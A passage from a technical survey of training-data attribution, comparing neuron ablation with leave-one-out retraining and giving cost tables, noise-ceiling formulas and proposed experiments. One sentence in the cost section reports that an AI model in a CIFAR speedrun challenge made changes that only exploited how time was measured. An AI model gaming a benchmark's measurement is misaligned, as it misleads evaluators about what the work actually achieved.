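$$O\big(T\log N+Q(t\log^2 N+N)\big)$$

This formula treats each final multiplication as a single quick operation. With 22 members and 50,000 sources, exact ablation takes about 550,000 runs of individual members per picture. The approximation takes the equivalent of about 484 member runs (22 × 22), plus one multiplication per source.

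### A worked example: 50,000 pictures

Jordan treats five minutes as a standard time for training a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. At that rate, one seed of leave-one-out retraining takes 50,001 runs, or about 174 days on one machine. Ten seeds take about 4.8 years. The runs are independent, so more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work.

Training 22 ensemble members takes 110 minutes, or about half that if each member trains for the usual number of epochs on its half of the data. Turn-over dropout takes one run of about five minutes.

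The estimate depends heavily on the assumed five minutes per training run. At the slow end, *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports about 30 minutes per network on older GPUs. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports a recipe that reaches 96% accuracy in 25.1 seconds. Jordan's fastest recipe reaches 94% in 3.29 seconds on one A100, a data-centre GPU, and *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) reports 3.68 seconds for a related recipe on a consumer graphics card. The research group Fulcrum asked AI models to beat the A100 record of 1.98 seconds. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, it reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reduced the time to 1.83 seconds, not counting changes that only exploited how Fulcrum measured time.

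| Time per run | Source | Retraining, one seed | Retraining, ten seeds | 22 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.83 seconds | Fulcrum | 25 hours | 11 days | 40 seconds |
| 3.29 seconds | Jordan | 46 hours | 19 days | 72 seconds |
| 25.1 seconds | *Auto Research* | 15 days | 146 days | 9 minutes |
| 5 minutes | assumed | 174 days | 4.8 years | 110 minutes |
| 30 minutes | *Deep Ensembles* | 2.9 years | 29 years | 11 hours |

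A complete round of leave-one-out retraining on CIFAR-10 is therefore now feasible on a single GPU. But influence depends on the training procedure, and these recipes are fast because they train differently. Jordan's 94% recipe, for example, trains for only 9.9 epochs, so each picture contributes directly to about ten gradient steps instead of the 50 in Maini and colleagues' experiments. The results might not hold for networks trained in other ways.

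### Costs that the run counts leave out

A developer must decide to use turn-over dropout or a coded ensemble before training. Someone who already has an ordinary network would have to train a new one, which may be less accurate, and the measurements would describe the new network rather than the original. An ensemble also adds computation after training, because every prediction requires running all its members.

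One training run may also be too few for a stable result. Kobayashi and colleagues used ten runs for their WikiText-2 scores with turn-over dropout. They also trained BERT for ten epochs instead of three, which made the influence estimates a little more stable but did not change accuracy. Generating the masks for all examples at once can use up the available memory, so they suggest building each mask by combining a few masks from a small shared set.

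Ablating an ordinary network needs no special training, but the researcher has to search for each example's neurons. Searching for all 50,000 pictures, a tenth of them mislabelled, would take about 730,000 rounds at the average channel counts Maini and colleagues found, with one channel switched off per round. If a round takes as long as a training step, the search is as much work as 150 of their training runs. Averaging over 30 networks, as they did, raises the total to about 4,500 runs. That is less than a tenth of the work of leave-one-out retraining with one seed, but far more than training 22 ensemble members.

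Influence functions and similar estimates avoid retraining, but someone must choose their settings. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that changing one such setting from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the accuracy score of one version of influence functions. The best settings also differed between datasets and models. The usual way to check a setting is to compare the estimates with retrained models, so careful tuning requires the retraining that the estimates were meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues propose a way to choose that one setting without retraining.

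### Cheaper ways to use retraining

A researcher who needs the influence of only a few examples can retrain without each of those in turn. Testing *M* examples with *R* seeds takes *R*(*M* + 1) runs, regardless of dataset size. *LoRIF* reports such a test with GPT-2, using 50 seeds and 50 text sequences chosen randomly from 1,024. The test took 2,550 runs, whereas testing every sequence would have taken 51,250.

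In the test, two ways of estimating influence had average rank correlations of 0.365 and 0.397 with the retraining results. The researchers chose the sequences before calculating any estimates, so the result is not limited to examples with large predicted effects. However, the reported margins of error account for the choice of queries but not of the 50 sequences, so the small difference between the two methods is less certain than it looks.

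Another option is to estimate every example's influence from one set of networks trained on random subsets, as Feldman and Zhang did. They prove that with *t* training runs, the average squared error of each estimate is at most

$$\frac{1}{pt}+\frac{1}{(1-p)t}+\frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}$$

where *p* is the share of the data included in each subset or the share left out, whichever is smaller. The number of examples does not appear in this formula. With subsets of 70%, *p* is 0.3, and 480 runs are enough for a typical error of 0.1 in the probability of a correct answer. At five minutes each, these runs take 40 hours. Direct retraining, which measures effects in the full dataset instead of in subsets, would take about five million runs for similar precision, or almost 48 years.

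Researchers can also share retrained networks. Many now test influence estimates with the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs of networks trained on random subsets of the training data. Wang and colleagues used 50 retrained models per experiment, on handwritten digits, a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and text. They avoided much of the retraining by reusing some networks that others had published. Their experiments still took about 100 hours on four A100 GPUs, excluding retraining.

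In November 2026, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse published a much larger set with their paper *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They trained 12,000 networks on CIFAR-10, using 300 random halves of the dataset with 40 seeds each, and published the networks' outputs on 2,000 queries. They did the same for a small part of MNIST. At five minutes per run, the CIFAR-10 set alone would take 42 days to reproduce.

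They used these networks to measure how much noise the choice of seed adds. For a typical CIFAR-10 query, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between subsets. If λ is this ratio and *R* is the number of seeds averaged for each subset, noise reduces the measured correlation to

$$\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

With the usual five seeds, even a perfect method would score only about 0.77. Vary and colleagues therefore estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it. This let them reproduce the usual five-seed score just as accurately with two to five times fewer training runs. They also corrected a bias that comes from using few subsets, which made 32 subsets as accurate as 96 had been. That test averaged 40 seeds per subset, so even 32 subsets required training 1,280 networks.

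The same noise makes the effect of one ordinary picture very hard to measure. Jordan describes a 2022 study in which Ilyas and colleagues trained three million networks and found that a network's output is roughly a linear function of which examples it was trained on. If so, the variance between random halves of the training data is about a quarter of the sum of the 50,000 squared effects. The variance between seeds is then about 43,000 times the average squared effect of a single picture. To get the error down to the size of that effect, a researcher using independent seeds would need about 86,000 runs with the picture and another 86,000 without it.

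By this rough calculation, the ten seeds in the worked example would be enough to detect only effects far larger than average, such as a mislabelled picture's effect on its own prediction. Sharing networks across pictures helps here too, because about 220,000 networks trained on random halves of the data would give the same precision for all 50,000 pictures at once. Ilyas and colleagues trained more than ten times as many.

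## Direct comparisons on small image models

Ablation needs much less training than retraining, so it matters whether the two methods pick out the same training examples. Dai and Gifford (2024) compared them directly, using diffusion models that generate small images in the style of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. One test removed whole classes and the other removed single images.

### Removing a whole class

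In the first test, Dai and Gifford treated each of the ten classes in a dataset as one source. They trained an ensemble of six diffusion models and removed a class by dropping every member that had trained on it. For comparison, they trained 11 ordinary diffusion models, one on all ten classes and ten with a different class left out of each.

These models don't classify images, so Dai and Gifford used a ResNet-18 to classify the generated pictures. They then calculated how often each class appeared before and after its removal, based on 5,100 pictures. They found that ablation and retraining produced comparable drops on both datasets.

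Oddly, after Dai and Gifford retrained the model without pullovers, the classifier labelled more pictures as pullovers than before. They attribute this to classifier error, since pullovers, dresses and shirts look alike at 28 by 28 pixels. They report that the classifier was 63.8% accurate on ordinary Fashion-MNIST test pictures and 80.8% on pictures altered to fool it. An attack should not raise accuracy, so the two figures may be swapped. Even at 80.8%, the classifier got about one picture in five wrong, whereas the MNIST classifier was 97.9% accurate.

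Both methods should pass this test easily, because removing a class takes away a tenth of the data, and a model trained without any 3s will rarely generate one. The effect on the other nine classes would be more informative. If each class trained three of the six members, ablating one class leaves three members, and any other class may have trained one, two or all three of them. Ablation could therefore make some of the remaining classes more common and others rarer, which retraining would not do. Dai and Gifford's charts show only how the frequency of the removed class changed.

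### Removing single pictures

The second test used 384 pictures from each dataset and an ensemble of 16 members. Dai and Gifford also trained 385 ordinary models, one on all the pictures and the other 384 each with a different picture removed. All 385 started from the same weights and saw the same batches in the same order, with an all-black image in place of the removed picture.

The ensemble and the ordinary model are different generators, so Dai and Gifford did not compare their lists of influential pictures directly. They compared each method with visual similarity instead, using three steps for each generated picture:

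1. Remove each training picture in turn, generate the picture again from the same noise, and list the eight training pictures whose removal changed it most.
2. List the eight training pictures that look most like the generated picture.
3. Check whether the two lists have at least one picture in common.

In the main version, both lists use Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. The table shows how many of 1,024 generated pictures had overlapping lists.

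| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 272 | 296 |
| Retraining | 283 | 306 |
| Differential ablation | 838 | 659 |
| Expected by chance | 159 | 159 |

The chance level follows from the length of the lists. A randomly chosen training picture has a probability of 8/384 of being among the eight most similar. The probability that all eight random choices miss that list is (1 − 8/384)⁸, or about 0.845, so the expected number of overlaps is

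$$1024\left[1-\left(1-\frac{8}{384}\right)^{8}\right]\approx 158.7$$

The standard deviation is about 12. This calculation allows the same picture to be chosen twice, which cannot happen in a real list, but excluding repeats changes the expected number only slightly, to 160.1. The results for ablation and retraining are both about 10 to 13 standard deviations above chance.

However, this baseline assumes that every training picture is equally likely to appear in a list of influential pictures. A few training pictures might appear in both the influence lists and the similarity lists of many generated pictures, which could raise the overlap even if neither list depended on the particular generated picture. A better baseline would compare each list of influential pictures with the similarity list of a different generated picture.

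The gap between ablation and retraining is small. On MNIST it is 11 pictures, with a standard error of about 20. Dai and Gifford repeated the comparison with four other measures of visual similarity, all based on neural networks. Retraining had the higher overlap in nine of the ten comparisons across both datasets. The largest gap was 273 to 236, or 1.9 standard errors. The comparisons within each dataset use the same lists of influential pictures, so the nine results are not independent pieces of evidence that retraining is closer to visual similarity.

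### Why similar overlap is weak evidence of agreement

Ablation and retraining each had overlapping lists for about 27% of the MNIST pictures, compared with nearly 16% expected by chance. If some generated pictures have a real overlap and the rest overlap only at the chance rate, the real overlaps make up about 13% of the pictures for ablation and 14% for retraining. For the large majority of pictures, the test provides almost no information about which training pictures either method selected.

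Even where both methods overlap with visual similarity, the overlapping training pictures may be different. The ablation and retraining lists could share no training pictures for any of the 1,024 generated pictures and still produce the totals of 272 and 283.

Correlations have the same limitation. If ablation scores have a correlation of *a* with visual similarity, and retraining scores have a correlation of *b* with it, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

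$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.3, the range is −0.82 to 1. Two methods can therefore be equally close to a third ranking even if their own rankings are in nearly opposite orders.

The result for differential ablation is another reason for doubt. Judged by the amount of overlap with visual similarity, exact ablation is far closer to retraining than to differential ablation, which is meant to approximate it. Either the approximation was poor in the two 16-member ensembles, or this overlap is a bad guide to whether two methods agree.

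Dai and Gifford warn that visual similarity can mislead, and they present the test only as evidence that ablation and retraining behave similarly. Later work supports the warning. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) used retraining without a whole group of pictures as the standard for testing how well other methods identified influential groups. Ranking groups by their resemblance to a generated picture was sometimes competitive on a measure that covers the top three groups, but typically worse at finding the most influential one.

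The choice of distance also affects which training pictures count as influential. Dai and Gifford measured influence by the distance between the original and regenerated pictures. Changing the distance measure altered their lists of the most influential pictures more than their lists of the most similar ones. They suggest that the measures agree better about small distances, which determine the most similar pictures, than about large ones, which determine the most influential.

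The design has two other weaknesses. Dai and Gifford trained only one ensemble and one set of retrained models per dataset, so they could not measure how consistent either method's results are across repeated runs. They also compared an ensemble whose members each trained on about half the pictures with single models that trained on nearly all of them, so the comparison mixes the effect of the method with the effect of the model.

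A researcher could fix the second problem by retraining only the eight ensemble members that were trained on the removed picture, this time without it. This would take eight short training runs for each of the 384 pictures, or 3,072 in total. The researcher could then use both the ablated and retrained ensembles to score the same fixed pictures instead of generating new ones, which would make the two lists of influential examples directly comparable. Murata and colleagues use such a score, a lower bound on the logarithm of the probability that a diffusion model assigns to a picture.

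### The closest experiments on classifiers

No published study seems to have compared ablation scores with true leave-one-out retraining, example by example, on a small image classifier. No one seems to have compared turn-over dropout with Feldman and Zhang's subset-based memorization scores either. Kobayashi and colleagues tested their scores using loss curves and data cleaning, and Liu and colleagues tested theirs using random labels and large groups of images.

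Maini and colleagues had the data for such a comparison. They counted the channels they had to switch off to flip a picture's prediction, and they also used published consistency scores. A picture's consistency score is the expected accuracy on that picture of networks trained on subsets of the data that exclude it. Networks usually fit nearly all of their training pictures, so when the subsets are almost as large as the full dataset, memorization is roughly one minus the consistency score. Maini and colleagues used the scores only to choose atypical pictures, those scoring below 0.5, for their experiments on layers. They did not report whether pictures with low scores needed fewer channels switched off.

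The channel count separated mislabelled pictures from clean ones, but this is much easier than ranking pictures as retraining would. Suppose a tenth of the pictures are mislabelled and, by both ablation and retraining, their average score is three standard deviations above that of clean pictures. The correlation over all the pictures would be 0.45 even if the two methods were uncorrelated within each group. A comparison that includes mislabelled pictures should therefore also report the correlation among the clean pictures alone.

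The most relevant evidence from retraining-based scores comes from *APEX*, in which Ren, Luo and Li (2026) added random noise to the activations throughout a trained network instead of ablating neurons. They ran each picture many times and recorded its "escape noise", the lowest noise level at which the network gives its usual prediction in no more than half the runs. At a noise level where the network still mostly classified a typical CIFAR-10 horse as a horse, its predictions for an atypical one had shifted towards "bird" or "airplane".

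Ren and colleagues found that escape noise correlated strongly with both memorization and consistency scores in ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Highly memorized pictures changed class at much lower noise levels. Adding noise inside one trained network can therefore predict a good deal about self-influence as measured by retraining.

But the noise affects every neuron, and the method does not link any neuron to a training example. Ren and colleagues found similar trends when they added noise to the picture itself. The correlation may therefore mean only that predictions for memorized pictures are fragile. Success at predicting retraining scores would be evidence that a search had found an example's neurons only if the search predicted the scores better than escape noise does.

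Schoepf and colleagues report results for both ablation and retraining, but for groups of 1,000 corrupted pictures rather than single examples. They give the share of corrupted pictures that got their true labels back, and a combined score that multiplies this share by accuracy on clean test pictures. With ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the combined score was 50.1% for example-tied dropout with the reserve off and 48.5% for retraining. With a vision transformer on SVHN, it was 51.4% for dropout and 56.4% for retraining. The first gap is well within the margin of error, and the second is about 1.1 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. Most of the retrained networks had still been trained on some of the corrupted pictures, so the figures do not show whether ablation has the same effect as removing all of them.

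### A direct test on a small classifier

Ablation and retraining are easier to compare on a classifier than on a generator, because the ablated network and the retrained one can both score the same test image. Turn-over dropout is convenient to test because it links every training example to neurons in advance.

A researcher would first train several networks with turn-over dropout on a few thousand CIFAR-10 pictures, a small enough set for one picture to have a noticeable effect. Each network gives ablation scores for all its training pictures. Before looking at any scores, the researcher would choose about 200 pictures and retrain without each one in turn. With ten seeds, this takes 10 × (200 + 1) = 2,010 runs. Even at the speeds reported for the full dataset, the runs would take under two hours with Jordan's 3.29-second recipe, or about a week at five minutes each.

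The retrained networks should keep the masks for the remaining pictures and have the same architecture as the ablated networks, because architecture can strongly affect the scores. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) trained a modest number of networks on random subsets, with 10% of the labels corrupted, and estimated the self-influence of the corrupted pictures. The scores were concentrated at high values in networks with batch normalization and clearly more spread out in networks without it. If only the ablated or only the retrained networks used batch normalization, a researcher could mistake its effect for a disagreement between ablation and retraining. A second set of retrained networks without masks would show whether the results also hold for ordinary networks.

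Both methods should measure the same behaviour, such as the loss on the query. The study of batch normalization measured influence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two sets of predicted probabilities. A distance is never negative, so it cannot show whether an example helped or hurt.

Wang and colleagues found that the stage of training at which they calculated influence scores could strongly affect the agreement with retraining, and that later stages were not always better. In one case, scores from epoch 5 did best on MNIST but poorly on the two-class version of CIFAR-10. Researchers should therefore choose the mask size, the masked layers and the stage of training on one set of queries and report results on another.

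Three measures of agreement would complement each other. The first is the rank correlation between ablation and retraining scores, calculated separately for each query. Pooling the queries could produce a high correlation just because both kinds of score are larger for some queries than for others.

The second is the overlap between the top *k* examples in each list, since most uses of influence scores concern only those examples. Two random lists of *k* examples out of *N* share *k*²/*N* examples on average, so two random lists of ten out of 200 would share an average of 0.5.

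The third is how often the methods agree on the sign of an effect. Chance agreement is 50% only if at least one method gives equal numbers of positive and negative scores. If 70% of each method's scores are positive, chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Examples with almost no effect will have random signs, so this comparison should include only examples whose retraining effect has a consistent sign across seeds.

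The margins of error should reflect the choice of training pictures as well as queries. With only 200 training pictures, a few unusual ones could change the result.

### Control neurons and known cases

Switching off random neurons would show how much of the agreement with retraining depends on finding the right ones. For turn-over dropout, the researcher can score each training picture with another picture's mask, and these scores should have almost no correlation with the retraining results. For a search in an ordinary network, the control should switch off the same number of channels as the search did, chosen at random from the same layers.

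The number of neurons matters because a search can return many more than necessary. *Finding NeMo* (2024) looked for neurons responsible for memorized pictures in a diffusion model. For prompts that made the model reproduce a training picture, the first stage of the search found a median of 26.5 neurons, and switching them off stopped the copying. A second stage cut the median to four. For prompts that reproduced only the general template of a training picture, the median fell from 674.5 to 21. The study also ran its method on 500 prompts that the model had not memorized. A search in a classifier needs a similar control, using pictures that the network never trained on.

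The researcher can also plant examples for which retraining should give a predictable result. In this table, the query is always the removed example.

| Example removed | Expected retraining effect | Ablation result that would indicate a problem | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mislabelled picture | large | small | poor isolation |
| One of two identical pictures with the same wrong label | near zero | large | missing compensation or poor selectivity |
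| Both of those pictures | large | small | poor isolation |
| An ordinary picture | near zero | large | poor selectivity |
| A picture the network never trained on | zero | consistently above or below zero | a flaw in how the method assigns neurons |

The duplicates should have a wrong label. The network can then learn that label only from the two copies, and if one is removed, it can still learn the label from the other. Retraining without an ordinary picture has little effect whether or not the picture has a duplicate, so duplicating one would reveal very little.

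Ablation for one of the copies could have a large effect because it damages what the network learned from many other pictures, or because the second copy does not compensate for the loss of the first. Broader damage should also change predictions for queries to which the duplicates are irrelevant, so testing those queries can help distinguish the two causes. If the cause is missing compensation, ablation and retraining should disagree mostly on queries where the second copy can replace the first.

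### The noise ceiling

Ablation and retraining both depend on random choices, and this noise lowers the correlation between their results even if the underlying effects are identical. A low correlation therefore does not necessarily mean that the two methods disagree. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation a researcher could expect if they agreed perfectly.

To calculate it, the researcher repeats each method with new seeds and measures how well it correlates with itself. Let *r*_A be this correlation for ablation and *r*_R the one for retraining. Each score has a stable part and a random part, and *r*_A and *r*_R are the shares of the variance that are stable. If the random parts are unrelated, they increase the spread of the scores without increasing how much the two methods vary together, so

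$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_A\,r_R}$$

If repeated measurements correlate at 0.36 for one method and 0.81 for the other, perfect agreement between the methods would produce an observed correlation of √(0.36 × 0.81) = 0.54. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.93, and 0.27 would correspond to 0.5. Vary and colleagues' correction for seed noise is the special case in which only retraining is noisy.

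Averaging over seeds raises the ceiling. The average of *k* runs correlates with another such average at

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With five seeds, 0.36 becomes 0.74 and 0.81 becomes 0.96, which raises the ceiling from 0.54 to 0.84.

For single examples, retraining can be much noisier than this. In K and Søgaard's MNIST experiment, retraining scores from different starting weights had a correlation of only 0.043. A noise-free method would have an expected correlation of about 0.21 with one such set of scores. A researcher would need to average scores over about 89 seeds for two such averages to have a correlation of 0.8. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore call leave-one-out noisy rather than broken.

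*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports high variability among retraining results on ImageNet and suggests removing groups of images instead of single images. Removing a group makes the effect easier to detect but changes the quantity being measured, as with *a* and *a*′ in the three-neuron model.

The formula is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations. If ablation and retraining share seeds, their random errors may be related, so the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling.

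The ablation repeats should also use newly drawn masks. If the masks stay the same, any error caused by the arbitrary assignment of neurons will recur in every run and look like a stable part of the score. The researcher would then overestimate how reliable ablation is and might mistake that error for a real difference between the methods.

### Interpreting a disagreement

If the observed correlation is close to the ceiling, the methods agree about as well as the noise allows, and using more seeds should raise the correlation. If it is well below the ceiling, the next step is to check the controls. If scores from randomly chosen neurons matched retraining equally well, the link between examples and neurons would add nothing, and the agreement would come from general properties of the query or the network.

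The methods might agree on which examples matter most but not on the size of their effects. Ablation would then be good enough for choosing examples to inspect by hand, but not for predicting how much the loss would change if an example were removed from training. The methods might also agree on self-influence but not on other queries. This would suggest that the assigned neurons hold what is peculiar to each example, while the features it shares with other pictures are elsewhere in the network.

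Opposite signs would be more serious, because an example worth keeping by one measure would be worth deleting by the other. This might happen with rare but correctly labelled pictures, such as the blond men in CelebA, because only retraining would also remove the useful general features that the network learned from them.

The pattern may also change during training. In the language model experiment in *Memorization Sinks*, the loss on repeated stories with the reserve off began to rise later in training. The researchers suggest that the shared neurons memorized some of the text at first and that further training reversed this. If the same happens in a classifier, ablation would remove more of an example's influence as training goes on, and agreement with retraining should improve for mislabelled pictures. If agreement gets worse instead, the indirect leak between neurons is a likelier explanation,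 since it can build up with every step that trains the two parts of the network together.
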